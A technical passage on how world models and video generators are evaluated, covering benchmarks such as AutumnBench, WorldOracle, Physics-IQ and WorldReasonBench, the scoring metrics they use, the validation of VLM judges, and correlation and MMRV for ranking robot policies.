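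Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small worlds made of coloured grid cells. Some imitate plant growth or sandcastles and others resemble Atari games, and in 17 of them the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks, making 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording with parts of the later frames hidden, and chooses what the hidden part of the last frame contains from six options.
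- In change detection, one rule of the world changes while the agent is acting, and the agent must identify the step at which it changed.
- In planning, the agent must turn part of the grid into a target pattern, and can no longer reset the world.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five AI models. They later added Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether the benchmark had become too easy.

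| | Overall | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (80th percentile) | 90.2% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

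Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human score, to represent someone who was making an effort. Each AI model had one attempt. The comparison therefore favours people, although that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

The three tasks also differ in how much a low score means. Random guessing scores 17% on masked frames. In planning, an agent that acted at random reached the target about 40% of the time within 1,000 steps, which was better than every model except Claude Opus 4.6. The random agent always succeeded in nine of the worlds. Change detection gives no credit for an answer more than one step early but partial credit for a late one. Under the published formula, an answer at twice the correct step scores about 0.71 and a very late one about 0.2, so an agent that always answered very late would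 roughly match Claude Opus 4.6's 19.8%.

A poor score does not necessarily mean a poor world model. Warrier and colleagues built an agent with access to the true rules of every world, and it still did worse than people on all three tasks. To do well, it also needed a good way to search for plans or reason about hidden events.

People explored more thoroughly than the models, which explains some of the gap. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of each world's rules on average, compared with 69.3% to 82.5% for the five original models. People also tended to reset the world and repeat almost the same actions, which suggests that they were changing one thing at a time to see what it did. The models reset much less often. In the masked-frame task, the models often kept the rules they had inferred earlier, even after noticing that the new recording contradicted them.

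Warrier and colleagues keep some AutumnBench problems private to limit leakage. The newest model they score is Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may do much better. On ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, ARC Prize's *Results* gives November 2026 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Its tasks differ from AutumnBench's, so these scores don't show how the models would do on AutumnBench, but they are a good reason not to treat 39.9% as the current limit there.

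### WorldPrediction

Shortcuts can spoil a test even when no test case has leaked. *WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can identify the action that changed one scene into another. The model receives images from before and after the action, then picks the action from four video clips. The clips show everyday work such as cooking, repairs and furniture assembly. In a harder version, the model must put three to ten actions in the correct order.

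If the correct clip came from the same recording as the two images, a model could find it by matching the kitchen tiles. Taking the wrong answers from that recording too makes this harder, but the correct clip could still match the images in small details, such as the position of a chopping board. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the correct clip with an "action equivalent", the same action filmed in another place or from another angle, and take the wrong answers from that setting. All four clips then have a different background from the images, so the model has to compare what happens in them.

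People score 100% only because of how the researchers selected the questions. For each version, two people answered each of 1,500 candidate questions, and the researchers kept only those that both got right, which left 825 for single actions and 570 for sequences. Random guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, had the best model score on single actions, at 57.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best on sequences, at 38.1%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

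Language models that received only written descriptions of the images and clips scored up to 55.6% on single actions, so much of the performance may come from general knowledge of how people cook and assemble furniture. Video generators scored between 26.1% and 30.5%. To get their answers, the researchers generated a video for each action and chose the action whose video had the last frame closest to the final image. A generator could therefore predict the right event and still be marked wrong because the lighting in its video was off.

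Chen and colleagues also trained small planners on two of their five video collections. The best planner scored 49.2% on sequences from those two collections but only 29.4% on the other three, which is not far above chance. Testing only on the two training collections would have hidden most of this weakness. For the cup robot, the benchmark can test whether a model recognises that someone lifted a cup rather than poured from it, but not whether the model can predict what would happen if the gripper were three centimetres to the left.

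### A split for the cup robot

Suppose a team wants its model to predict whether reaches will succeed with any cup, at any fill level, on a wooden or a glass table. Operators record 20 sessions of 100 reaches each, using eight cups that are never more than 60% full. They use one of them, a metal mug, only on the wooden table. The team trains on 16 whole sessions, uses two for validation and keeps two for testing.

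It then records four more test sets of 200 reaches, after training ends. One uses two new cups, another puts the metal mug on the glass table, and a third uses cups that are 80% to 100% full. For the last, the team sets up 50 starting scenes and tries four commands from each, including reaches that are off-centre or too fast. Imagine these results, where a model is right if it correctly predicts whether the gripper lifts the cup:

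| Test set (200 reaches each) | Always predicting a lift | The team's model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cups, new sessions | 95% | 97% |
| New cups | 90% | 94% |
| Metal mug on the glass table | 85% | 92% |
| Nearly full cups | 60% | 62% |
| Altered commands | 30% | 82% |

The 97% is weak evidence that the model uses the commands, because a model that ignored them would do almost as well. The 82% is much better evidence. On nearly full cups, the model beats always predicting a lift by only four reaches out of 200, which could easily be luck.

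The team should either remove nearly full cups from the contract or record some for training. If it trains on them, it can still use the old test set to check new reaches with full cups, but not to test whether the model can predict beyond the fill levels in its training data. The team tested only two new cups, so "any cup" is too broad a claim, and it would do better to name the sizes and materials it has tried. The contract should also name the arm and gripper, because none of these tests involved another robot.

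## Scoring predicted outcomes

The cup team counted each prediction as right or wrong. Most world models output video, so scoring them requires reducing the difference between two videos to a number. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Of these, 43 score the quality of predictions or generated video without using that output to choose actions. The choice of formula therefore affects much of what the field counts as progress.

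### Pixel errors

Mean squared error (MSE) compares a predicted image with the real one pixel by pixel:

MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the real brightness of pixel i and x̂ᵢ is the predicted brightness. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible brightness, which is 1 in these examples. A higher PSNR is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels. In the earlier worked example, Models A and B had MSEs of 0.005 and 0.01 on the reach that missed, so their PSNRs are 23 and 20 decibels. PSNR ranks images in the same order as MSE, so it also scores Model A higher, even though Model A drew the wrong outcome.

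Squared error has a second fault when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a wobbling cup is equally likely to fall left or right. The cup is white (brightness 1), the table is black (0), and the cup covers 100 of the image's 10,000 pixels wherever it lands. One model picks a side and draws a sharp cup there. Another draws a half-bright cup on each side.

| Prediction | MSE if the cup falls left | MSE if it falls right | Average |
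|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cup on the left | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Half-bright cup on each side | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The blurred image has half the average error, although it shows something that never happens. This is true in general, because the expected squared error of a pixel splits into two parts:

E[(x − x̂)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − x̂)²

The expected MSE is the variance of the possible images plus the squared error between the prediction and their average. The variance comes from chance, and no prediction can reduce it. The squared error is zero only when the model predicts the average image. A model with a low MSE may therefore be one that blurs the uncertain parts of an image. If a cup could end up in either of two places, for example, the average image shows a faint cup in each, and a planner can't use it to choose which way to move the gripper.

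Testers sometimes generate several rollouts from the model and score only the one closest to the real video. This removes the reward for blurring but encourages wide guessing. A model that always generates one fall in each direction would get a perfect score even if the real cup fell left 99% of the time.

### SSIM, LPIPS and Fréchet video distance

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a window x in one image and the matching window y in the other, it is:

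SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

The μs are the average brightnesses, the σ²s are the variances, σ_xy is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Model B's excess brightness has little effect on this score, since a window with an average brightness of 0.5 would still score about 0.98. Blur lowers the score more because it reduces the variance. But the final score is an average over the whole image, and most windows show only the table. This may be why SSIM barely rose in Kang and colleagues' experiment on new combinations of objects, even as implausible videos became much rarer.

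Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes the predicted and actual images through a neural network trained to recognise objects, then measures the distance between the network's internal features. Its designers weighted the features to match people's judgements of which of two altered images looked closer to an original. LPIPS is lower for better predictions. It penalises blur and tolerates small changes in texture that people would hardly notice. It may also give little weight to a gap of a few pixels between a gripper and a cup's handle, which people looking at the whole image may hardly notice, even though that gap decides whether the robot lifts the cup.

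Fréchet video distance (FVD) doesn't compare a prediction with its own outcome at all. It compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones, and Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, point out that the two sets need not match. A network first turns each video into a list of features. The tester then calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set:

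FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low FVD means that the generated videos look like the real ones as a group. Suppose a test set has videos of 50 reaches that lift the cup and 50 that miss. If a model generates exactly those 100 videos but pairs every lift with the commands for a miss and every miss with the commands for a lift, its FVD will be zero, the best possible score, even though every prediction is wrong.

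### Scores for probabilities

A model can represent chance better by giving a probability than by drawing two faint cups. Some models estimate the probability of success directly. With a video model, the tester can generate 20 rollouts from the same image and commands. If 14 of them show the cup being lifted, the model's estimate is 70%.

The log score is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better for both. They are "proper" scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best average score by giving the true probability. For the Brier score, this follows from the same algebra as the blurred cup. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is:

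q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is lowest when p = q. The blurred image and the 50% estimate are both averages over possible futures, but the estimate is useful to a planner.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of the reaches it gives a 70% chance of success, about 70% should succeed. To measure calibration, a tester groups reaches with similar predictions, finds the gap between the predicted and actual success rates in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups.

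Suppose half of the test reaches are centred on the cup and lift it 90% of the time, while the other half are off-centre and lift it 10% of the time. Three models would have these expected scores:

| Predicted chance of a lift (centred, off-centre) | Correct yes-or-no predictions | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90%, 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
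| 99%, 1% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.47 |

The model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing a reach, so calibration is not enough. Counting correct predictions can't separate the other two models. The Brier score separates them slightly, and the log score separates them clearly because it penalises confident mistakes more. If the overconfident model predicted 100% instead of 99%, one miss would make its log score infinite. A tester who estimates probabilities by counting rollouts can easily get a prediction of 100%, since all 20 may agree. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22, or about 95%.

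Brier scores from different test sets aren't comparable. On the skilled operators' recordings, where 95% of reaches lift the cup, a model that always predicts 95% has a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks better than the 0.09 of the best model in the table. A tester should therefore report the score of a constant prediction on the same data. Calibration is also hard to measure in small groups. If 20 reaches each have a 70% chance of success, the share that succeed will often be 10 percentage points away from 70% by chance.

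### WorldOracle's paired executions

For *WorldOracle*, the open-loop test introduced earlier, Duan and colleagues paired every sequence of commands with a video of what a real robot or person did. The four tasks involve different kinds of motion: fruit is rigid, towels fold, water flows and drawers slide along a track. The test episodes show three kinds of body. People controlled the AgiBot G2 robot in 100 episodes and a robot called YAM in 75, and 100 more show human hands. A learned policy called π0.5 controlled the AgiBot G2 in the remaining 60.

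Failed attempts are about twice as common in the test episodes that people recorded as in the AgiBot training data (40% against 20%). Annotators split every episode into separate attempts, such as a single grasp, and marked the frame that shows how each attempt ended. Duan and colleagues then scored four things, each from 0 to 100.

Physical state correctness measures how well the generated frame matches the real outcome of an attempt. GPT-5.5 receives the real final frame and writes short criteria, such as "The blue towel is hanging over the rod". It later receives the generated frame and marks each criterion as met or not. The score for an attempt is the share of criteria met, and the score for an episode is the average over its attempts.

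Interaction spatial alignment concerns position. A vision network matches points on the real arm and objects to points in the generated image, and the score depends on how far they have moved:

score = 100 × q_d × q_c³

The distance term q_d is 1 if the typical displacement is at most 30 pixels and falls linearly to 0 at 150 pixels. The confidence term q_c measures how reliable the matches are, and it is cubed so that a model can't score well when the network can barely find the object. At a displacement of 90 pixels, q_d is 0.5, so the score is 50 with perfect confidence but about 26 with a q_c of 0.8.

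Key interaction area fidelity measures appearance only around the arm and the objects, so the table doesn't dominate the score. It combines PSNR, LPIPS and the similarity of V-JEPA 2 features. Duan and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 to 1 and take the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. If any of the three is 0, the whole score is 0, so a sharp image of the wrong thing can't score well just because two components are good.

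Multi-view action coherence applies the position measure to the robot's arm in the views from three cameras. It detects when a model draws the arm correctly in the head camera's view but misplaces it in the wrist camera's view. Only models that generate all three views receive this score.

### Correct arms and wrong objects

Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the AgiBot G2. In this table, the first number in each cell covers the first 30 seconds of the episode, and the second covers the full episode, about two minutes.

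| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Key area | Multi-view | Average of first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 / 60.3 | 81.4 / 73.5 | 67.6 / 56.2 | 97.5 / 97.0 | 73.9 / 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 / 33.4 | 67.4 / 25.3 | 41.4 / 21.1 | – | 54.0 / 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 / 38.0 | 54.0 / 18.1 | 44.4 / 25.2 | – | 50.6 / 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 / 38.3 | 57.1 / 29.4 | 40.5 / 23.5 | 65.6 / 39.3 | 49.6 / 30.4 |
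| IRASim | 55.6 / 42.1 | 54.0 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 25.5 | – | 49.2 / 35.0 |

GE-Sim 2.0 scores highest on every measure, though its developers had already trained it on a closely related robot. All five models get worse as the rollout gets longer. Between 30 seconds and the full episode, Cosmos 3 loses about half of its average score, and the ranking of the four models behind GE-Sim 2.0 reverses, so a test on short clips would not show which model is second best for long rollouts.

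The most useful result comes from scoring the arm and the objects separately. In the first 30 seconds, IRASim scores 78.8 for the position of the arm but 29.1 for the position of the objects, and Cosmos 3 scores 89.4 and 45.4. Duan and colleagues found this gap in every model, on both robots and on human hands. The gap makes sense because the commands almost determine where the arm goes, whereas where a piece of fruit ends up depends on contact, friction and a few millimetres at the fingertips. In one drawer episode, a model scored 80.8 for spatial alignment but 0 for physical state, because its prediction left the green drawer open when the real robot had closed all the drawers.

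A model can also get the physical state right but the motion wrong. In a towel episode, a model correctly showed the yellow towel in the gripper and scored 100 for physical state, but it scored 9.7 for alignment because its arm and towel followed a very different path. A wrong path matters less than a wrong physical state for estimating a success rate, but either error could harm a policy trained on the generated video.

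Chance affects these scores, and the formulas can't correct for it. Each sequence of commands has only one real execution. If the same commands can end with a piece of fruit either held or dropped, even a perfect model will lose points when its rollout shows the outcome that didn't occur in the real execution. Repeating some of the real executions would show how much of the shortfall from 100 comes from chance.

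### Checking WorldOracle's own measures

To test the measures, Duan and colleagues showed 119 people pairs of predictions next to the real video and asked which did better on a given measure. Across 128 pairs, people agreed with the scores between 88.1% and 93.2% of the time. The researchers also damaged images on purpose. Increasing blur around the fruit and the robot's arm reduced one key-area score from 100 to 81.2, 61.5 and then 43.7, while heavy blur in the background left it at 100.

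The evidence for the outcome measure, which depends on GPT-5.5, is more mixed. When GPT-5.5 judged the real final frames, it marked 100% of the criteria as met. This shows that it rarely rejects a correct outcome, but not that it detects incorrect ones. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the final frame of 40 attempts with the one from the previous attempt, which contradicted the criterion. The physical state score fell by 67.9% on average, which they take as evidence that the measure responds to wrong outcomes. It does, but a perfect judge would have brought the score close to zero, and GPT-5.5 seems to have accepted roughly a third of the outdated frames.

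GPT-5.5's judging instructions may explain some of this. In the water task, the judge must accept a criterion that describes a cup as empty unless water is especially obvious, and must accept one that describes a cup as containing water unless the cup is clearly empty. A generated cup too blurred to show whether it holds water would pass either way. Models generally do well on physical state in this task. Duan and colleagues suggest this may be because cups are large and easy to locate, but lenient judging could also be a reason.

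Partial credit may also inflate the scores. The criteria for the fruit task cover every piece of fruit whose position is clear, including untouched fruit. If a scene has four pieces of fruit and the robot moves one, a model that only repeats the first image could still meet three of the four criteria. Scoring the repeated first image as a baseline would show how large this effect is.

### A convincing success can be the wrong answer

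In one of *WorldOracle*'s fruit-picking episodes, the real gripper closes on nothing, but the video generated from the same commands shows it lifting the fruit. The generated video is physically plausible, so a viewer would need the real recording to see that it predicts the wrong outcome for those commands.

A test of physical plausibility can therefore reject a model whose cups pass through tables, but it can't detect a model that predicts a believable success for every attempt that actually fails. Plausibility tests are still useful because they don't require a robot and can cover far more situations than four tabletop tasks. They differ mainly in where the correct answer comes from.

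### Physics-IQ

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which takes its answers from real experiments but involves no robot or commands. A model sees the start of a scene and a short description, and must generate the next five seconds. The 66 experiments cover solids, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism. In one, a ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The researchers carried out each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles.

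Three of its four measures compare where in the image movement occurs, when it occurs and how much there is. They divide the area that moves in both videos by the total area that moves in either. The fourth is mean squared error (MSE). The second take of each experiment provides a ceiling, because no model should have to match the first take more closely than a repeat of the real experiment does.

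Rädsch and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2026 and gave every video its own score:

s = ¼ [min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_M / r_M)]

The sum covers the three overlap measures M. Each v compares the generated video with the first take, and each r compares the second take with the first. If the two real takes overlap by 0.6 on each measure and the generated video overlaps with the first take by 0.3, the model scores 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 on each measure. If its MSE is four times the MSE between the two real takes, it scores 0.25 for MSE, and its total is (0.25 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or about 44%.

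Their audit found that 69 of the 198 prompts were unclear. Some left out information needed to predict the outcome, such as how fast a ball was rolling, and others were wrong about what happened. In 59 of the videos, the measures also picked up movement unrelated to the experiment. Correcting these faults changed the order of the six models the researchers tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. The Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The new formula alone left the order unchanged, so the prompts and the unrelated movement were responsible.

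Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A score for a model that runs on its developer's servers needs a date, because the developer can change the model without changing its name.

### Minimal pairs

Another kind of test measures whether a model can tell a possible event from an impossible one. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses videos of virtual scenes to test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, they don't change into other objects, they move along continuous paths, and they don't pass through each other. Each scene has two possible clips and two impossible ones (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). For example, a cup might pass behind a screen and reappear in one clip, but vanish behind it in another.

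Testers of video-prediction models measure "surprise", which is how far each new frame differs from the model's prediction. The method comes from research on infants, who look longer at events they don't expect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that if a model's predictions capture real physics, possible videos should produce less surprise than impossible ones. A flickering shadow can also cause a large prediction error, so the possible and impossible videos need to be as alike as they can be in everything except the physics.

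When *IntPhys 2* appeared, most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while people were almost perfect.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* also describes the Minimal Video Pairs benchmark (MVP), which applies the idea to models that answer questions. Two clips look almost the same and come with the same question, but the correct answers are opposite. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. For example, if the question is whether a cup will fall, a model that has learned that cups near the edge of a table usually fall will answer yes to both clips. It would get 50% if each answer were scored separately, but it gets 0% on pairs. Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time.

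The *IntPhys 2* scores are from 2025, and newer models may do much better. Both benchmarks also measure recognition, which is easier to score than prediction but further from what a robot needs. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that a video generator can contain a clear signal of whether motion is plausible and still generate implausible motion. A good score on minimal pairs would not show that a model can predict where a cup will land.

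### Benchmarks that rely on a judge

If the test is an open-ended prompt and nobody filmed the outcome, a person or a VLM has to decide whether the generated video is right. *WorldModelBench* (2025) tests video generators this way in several areas of application. *AxE* (2026) lists the benchmark's criteria as instruction following, physical adherence and common sense. The benchmark's developers used people's labels of generated videos to train a judge model that scores new ones. They also report that training a generator to get higher scores from this judge improves it as a world model. Anyone who trains a generator this way then needs a different judge, or people, to test it.

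*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a video generator an image and an instruction, and checks whether the video shows what should follow. Its 436 cases fall into 22 categories, grouped under world knowledge, human behaviour, logic and the handling of information such as text and charts. In one case, the video should show what happens when someone pulls a tablecloth away quickly. In another, which has little to do with physics, it should show how a home changes as Christmas approaches.

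Each case comes with five to seven questions about the video. A VLM answers them from the video, and a language model compares its answers with a key. Some questions concern what is visible in a frame, while others concern the order of events or their causes. The main score combines overall accuracy with accuracy on the questions about order and cause:

score = accuracy^0.8 × (order-and-cause accuracy)^0.2

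This lowers the score of a model that draws the right ending without a believable path to it. Seedance 2.0, for example, answered 41.2% of the questions correctly and roughly 35% of those about order and cause, which gave it the best score, 39.8.

| Generator | Overall | World knowledge | Human behaviour | Logic | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 47.6 |
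| Veo 3.1-Fast | 35.3 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 25.7 | 28.6 |
| Sora 2 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 37.3 |
| Kling | 32.7 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 35.7 |
| Wan 2.6 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 26.2 | 35.5 |
| Six open-source models | 14.4–17.9 | 13.3–22.9 | 8.1–22.8 | 7.1–16.4 | 15.0–24.7 |

There is no human score for comparison. Some of the shortfall from 100 may come from the answer key, because many of the prompts have more than one reasonable answer. For example, a man who notices that a woman has dropped her wallet may pick it up, call out to her or keep walking. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers in the key, and two people checked a random subset of them.

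Such a key can easily be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Wu and colleagues imagine a video of an apple dropping from a branch and list a straight path instead of a curved one as a possible error. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* repeats the example. But an apple that drops from a still branch falls in a straight line, and it curves only if something pushes it sideways. A judge using this example as its key would mark a correct video wrong.

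### How VLM judges fail

Wu and colleagues also tested how often VLM judges agree with people. Fifteen trained annotators rated about 1,400 videos, which gave roughly 6,000 pairs where the researchers knew which video people preferred. The best VLM judge agreed with people on 74% of these pairs, excluding ties. On cases about text, numbers and charts, agreement fell to between 58% and 66%.

The judge made some errors because it saw only eight frames from each video, whatever the video's length. Sora 2's clips lasted 8 or 12 seconds and showed more events in those eight frames, which the judge often treated as evidence of better reasoning. It ranked the two versions of Sora 2 first and second among 11 models, whereas people ranked them fifth and sixth. Eight frames can also miss a brief event, such as a gripper losing its hold on a cup for half a second and regaining it before the next frame.

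Judges are also less reliable when two videos are close in quality. When people's ratings differed by more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale, the judge agreed with them 89.1% of the time, but this fell to 47.5% when the difference was 0.5 or less. Developers comparing two versions of one model will usually be judging videos that are this close.

The structured questions produced a ranking of the 11 models that had a correlation of 0.955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.804 for direct comparisons of two videos. Both correlations make the judges look more accurate than they are, because six of the models were commercial systems that people clearly preferred to the other five. A judge that only separated these two groups, and ordered the models within each at random, would have an average correlation of 0.75, so direct comparison was barely better than that.

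The human ratings also measure more than correctness. Reasoning counted for 40% of each rating, consistency over time for 30% and visual appeal for 30%. A judge's agreement with these ratings therefore depends partly on picking attractive videos, the tendency that validation should detect.

### Validating a judge

For the cup robot, the judge has the simpler task of deciding whether a generated video shows a lift. A tester can validate the judge by comparing its answers with labels from people who don't know the commands or which model made each video. They should label a few hundred generated videos, including plenty of misses, near misses and blurred endings. Real videos would be too easy a test because generated ones contain faults that no camera produces.

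The tester should then report two error rates instead of one accuracy figure. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the videos that show a lift but also accepts 30% of those that show a miss. If 40% of a model's videos really show a lift, the judge will report:

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 30% = 56%

The judge is right about 80% of the videos, which sounds respectable, but it overstates the success rate by 16 percentage points. If the tester knows both error rates, the true share can be recovered:

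(56% − 30%) / (95% − 30%) = 40%

This correction works only if the error rates stay the same, and they may not. A model that blurs the gripper will fool the judge more often than one that draws it sharply, so a comparison between the two would favour the blurrier model. The tester should therefore label some videos from every model and repeat the check for each new model or version of the judge. Trying a judge from another developer is an easy extra test. When Wu and colleagues did this with three families of VLM, all three did worst on cases about text and numbers, but their agreement with people differed by about 10 percentage points.

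## Checking whether the model ranks policies correctly

Once the cup team has a reliable judge, it can use the world model to estimate how often a policy lifts the cup. Teams want these estimates because real trials take so much work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2,500 trials of the OpenVLA policy that took 100 hours of human work. The estimates are useful only if they agree with real results, and tests at level L6 measure that agreement.

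### Running policies inside the model

The test uses several policies that stay fixed throughout. The team runs each policy on the real robot from, say, 80 starting scenes, photographs each scene before the arm moves, and records whether the robot lifts the cup. The team then repeats the trials as closed-loop rollouts inside the world model, starting each one from the matching photograph. A person or a VLM judges whether each rollout shows the robot lifting the cup, and the share that do is the policy's predicted success rate.

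The real trials and the rollouts should start from the same scenes, because otherwise a difference in difficulty between the two sets could look like an error in the model. These scenes should also be absent from the model's training data. The policies must be developed outside the model, because a policy optimised inside it may have learned to exploit its errors. Such exploitation requires a separate test.

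A policy may act differently on generated images even if the objects in them move correctly, as with Model B's overbright images. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, measured a similar effect in a physics simulator built from video scans of real rooms. When they gave a policy simulated images while a real arm supplied the motion, its performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. When they gave it real images and simulated motion, its performance did not fall.

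### Pearson correlation and MMRV

Most studies compare predicted and real success rates with two measures. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Pᵢ its predicted rate, with averages R̄ and P̄ over N policies. The Pearson correlation is:

r = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Pᵢ − P̄) / √(Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)²)

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line.

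The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the model misranks i and j, otherwise 0]

For each policy, the tester finds the others that the model wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. MMRV is the average of these differences, and the best score is zero. Swapping a good policy with a bad one raises the score more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

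Suppose the cup team tests three policies with two world models:

| | Real rate | Model C predicts | Model D predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Policy 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Policy 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Pearson r | | 0.88 | 1 |
| MMRV | | 0.13 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.12 | 0.20 |

For Model C, the numerator of r is 0.135 and the two sums of squares are 0.127 and 0.185, so r = 0.135 / √(0.127 × 0.185), or about 0.88. Model C misranks Policies 1 and 2, whose real success rates differ by 0.2. Each therefore contributes 0.2 to the sum in the MMRV and Policy 3 contributes nothing, so the MMRV is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Even with a correlation of 0.88, a team that relied on Model C would choose Policy 2, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than Policy 1's.

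A useful baseline is a model that predicts the same rate for every policy. Its correlation is undefined because its predictions don't vary. The formula for MMRV counts a tie against the worse policy of each pair, so the baseline scores (0 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.23, on these three policies.

### Correlation does not test calibration

Model D adds 20 percentage points to every real rate. This raises P̄ by the same amount, so every difference Pᵢ − P̄ is unchanged, r stays at 1 and MMRV stays at 0. But if the team needs a policy that lifts the cup at least 75% of the time, Model D's predictions would lead it to accept Policy 2, which has a predicted rate of 80% but a real rate of 60%. Model C has a lower correlation than Model D but a smaller average error.

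Jain and colleagues describe a simulation with a high r and a low MMRV as well calibrated and say it preserves "absolute success trends". Model D is a counterexample if "absolute" refers to the rates themselves. Rescaling the predicted rates also leaves r unchanged. For example, a model that predicted 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 for policies with real rates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 would have a perfect correlation, even though it halved every difference between the policies.

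A study should therefore report the average signed error as well, to show whether the model's predictions are too high or too low overall. If the bias is consistent, the team can fit a line from predicted to real rates on some policies and use it to correct the predictions for others. The team should check the corrected rates on policies left out of the fit, since a bias measured on weak policies may not apply to strong ones.

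### How little a few policies prove

Real trials are expensive, so researchers often calculate r from fewer than ten policies. Fisher's approximation gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. It converts r to a scale on which its error is close to a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(N − 3)

For r = 0.978 from five policies, z is 2.25 and the standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z is 2.25 ± 1.39, or 0.86 to 3.64, which converts back to correlations from about 0.70 to 0.999. Twenty policies with the same r would narrow the interval to 0.94 to 0.99. The method assumes that the policies are a random sample from a population whose success rates follow a bell curve. Researchers usually pick policies by hand, so the interval is only a guide.

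The choice of policies also affects r. Suppose four policies have real rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.10, and a model predicts 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.10. The model ranks the three good policies in reverse order, but r is 0.97 because the bad policy's rate is so far below the rest. MMRV is only 0.06 because the misranked policies have similar real rates. Such a model could be used to reject a broken policy, but it would mislead a developer choosing among good ones, which is usually the task when comparing several versions of one policy.

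Chance in the real trials can also change how policies rank. If two policies have true success rates of 80% and 75% and each gets 20 trials, the worse one will score higher more than a quarter of the time. Even a world model that predicted the true rates exactly would then appear to misrank them, so a small MMRV can come entirely from this chance variation. More trials reduce this problem, but they don't replace testing more policies.

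### Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

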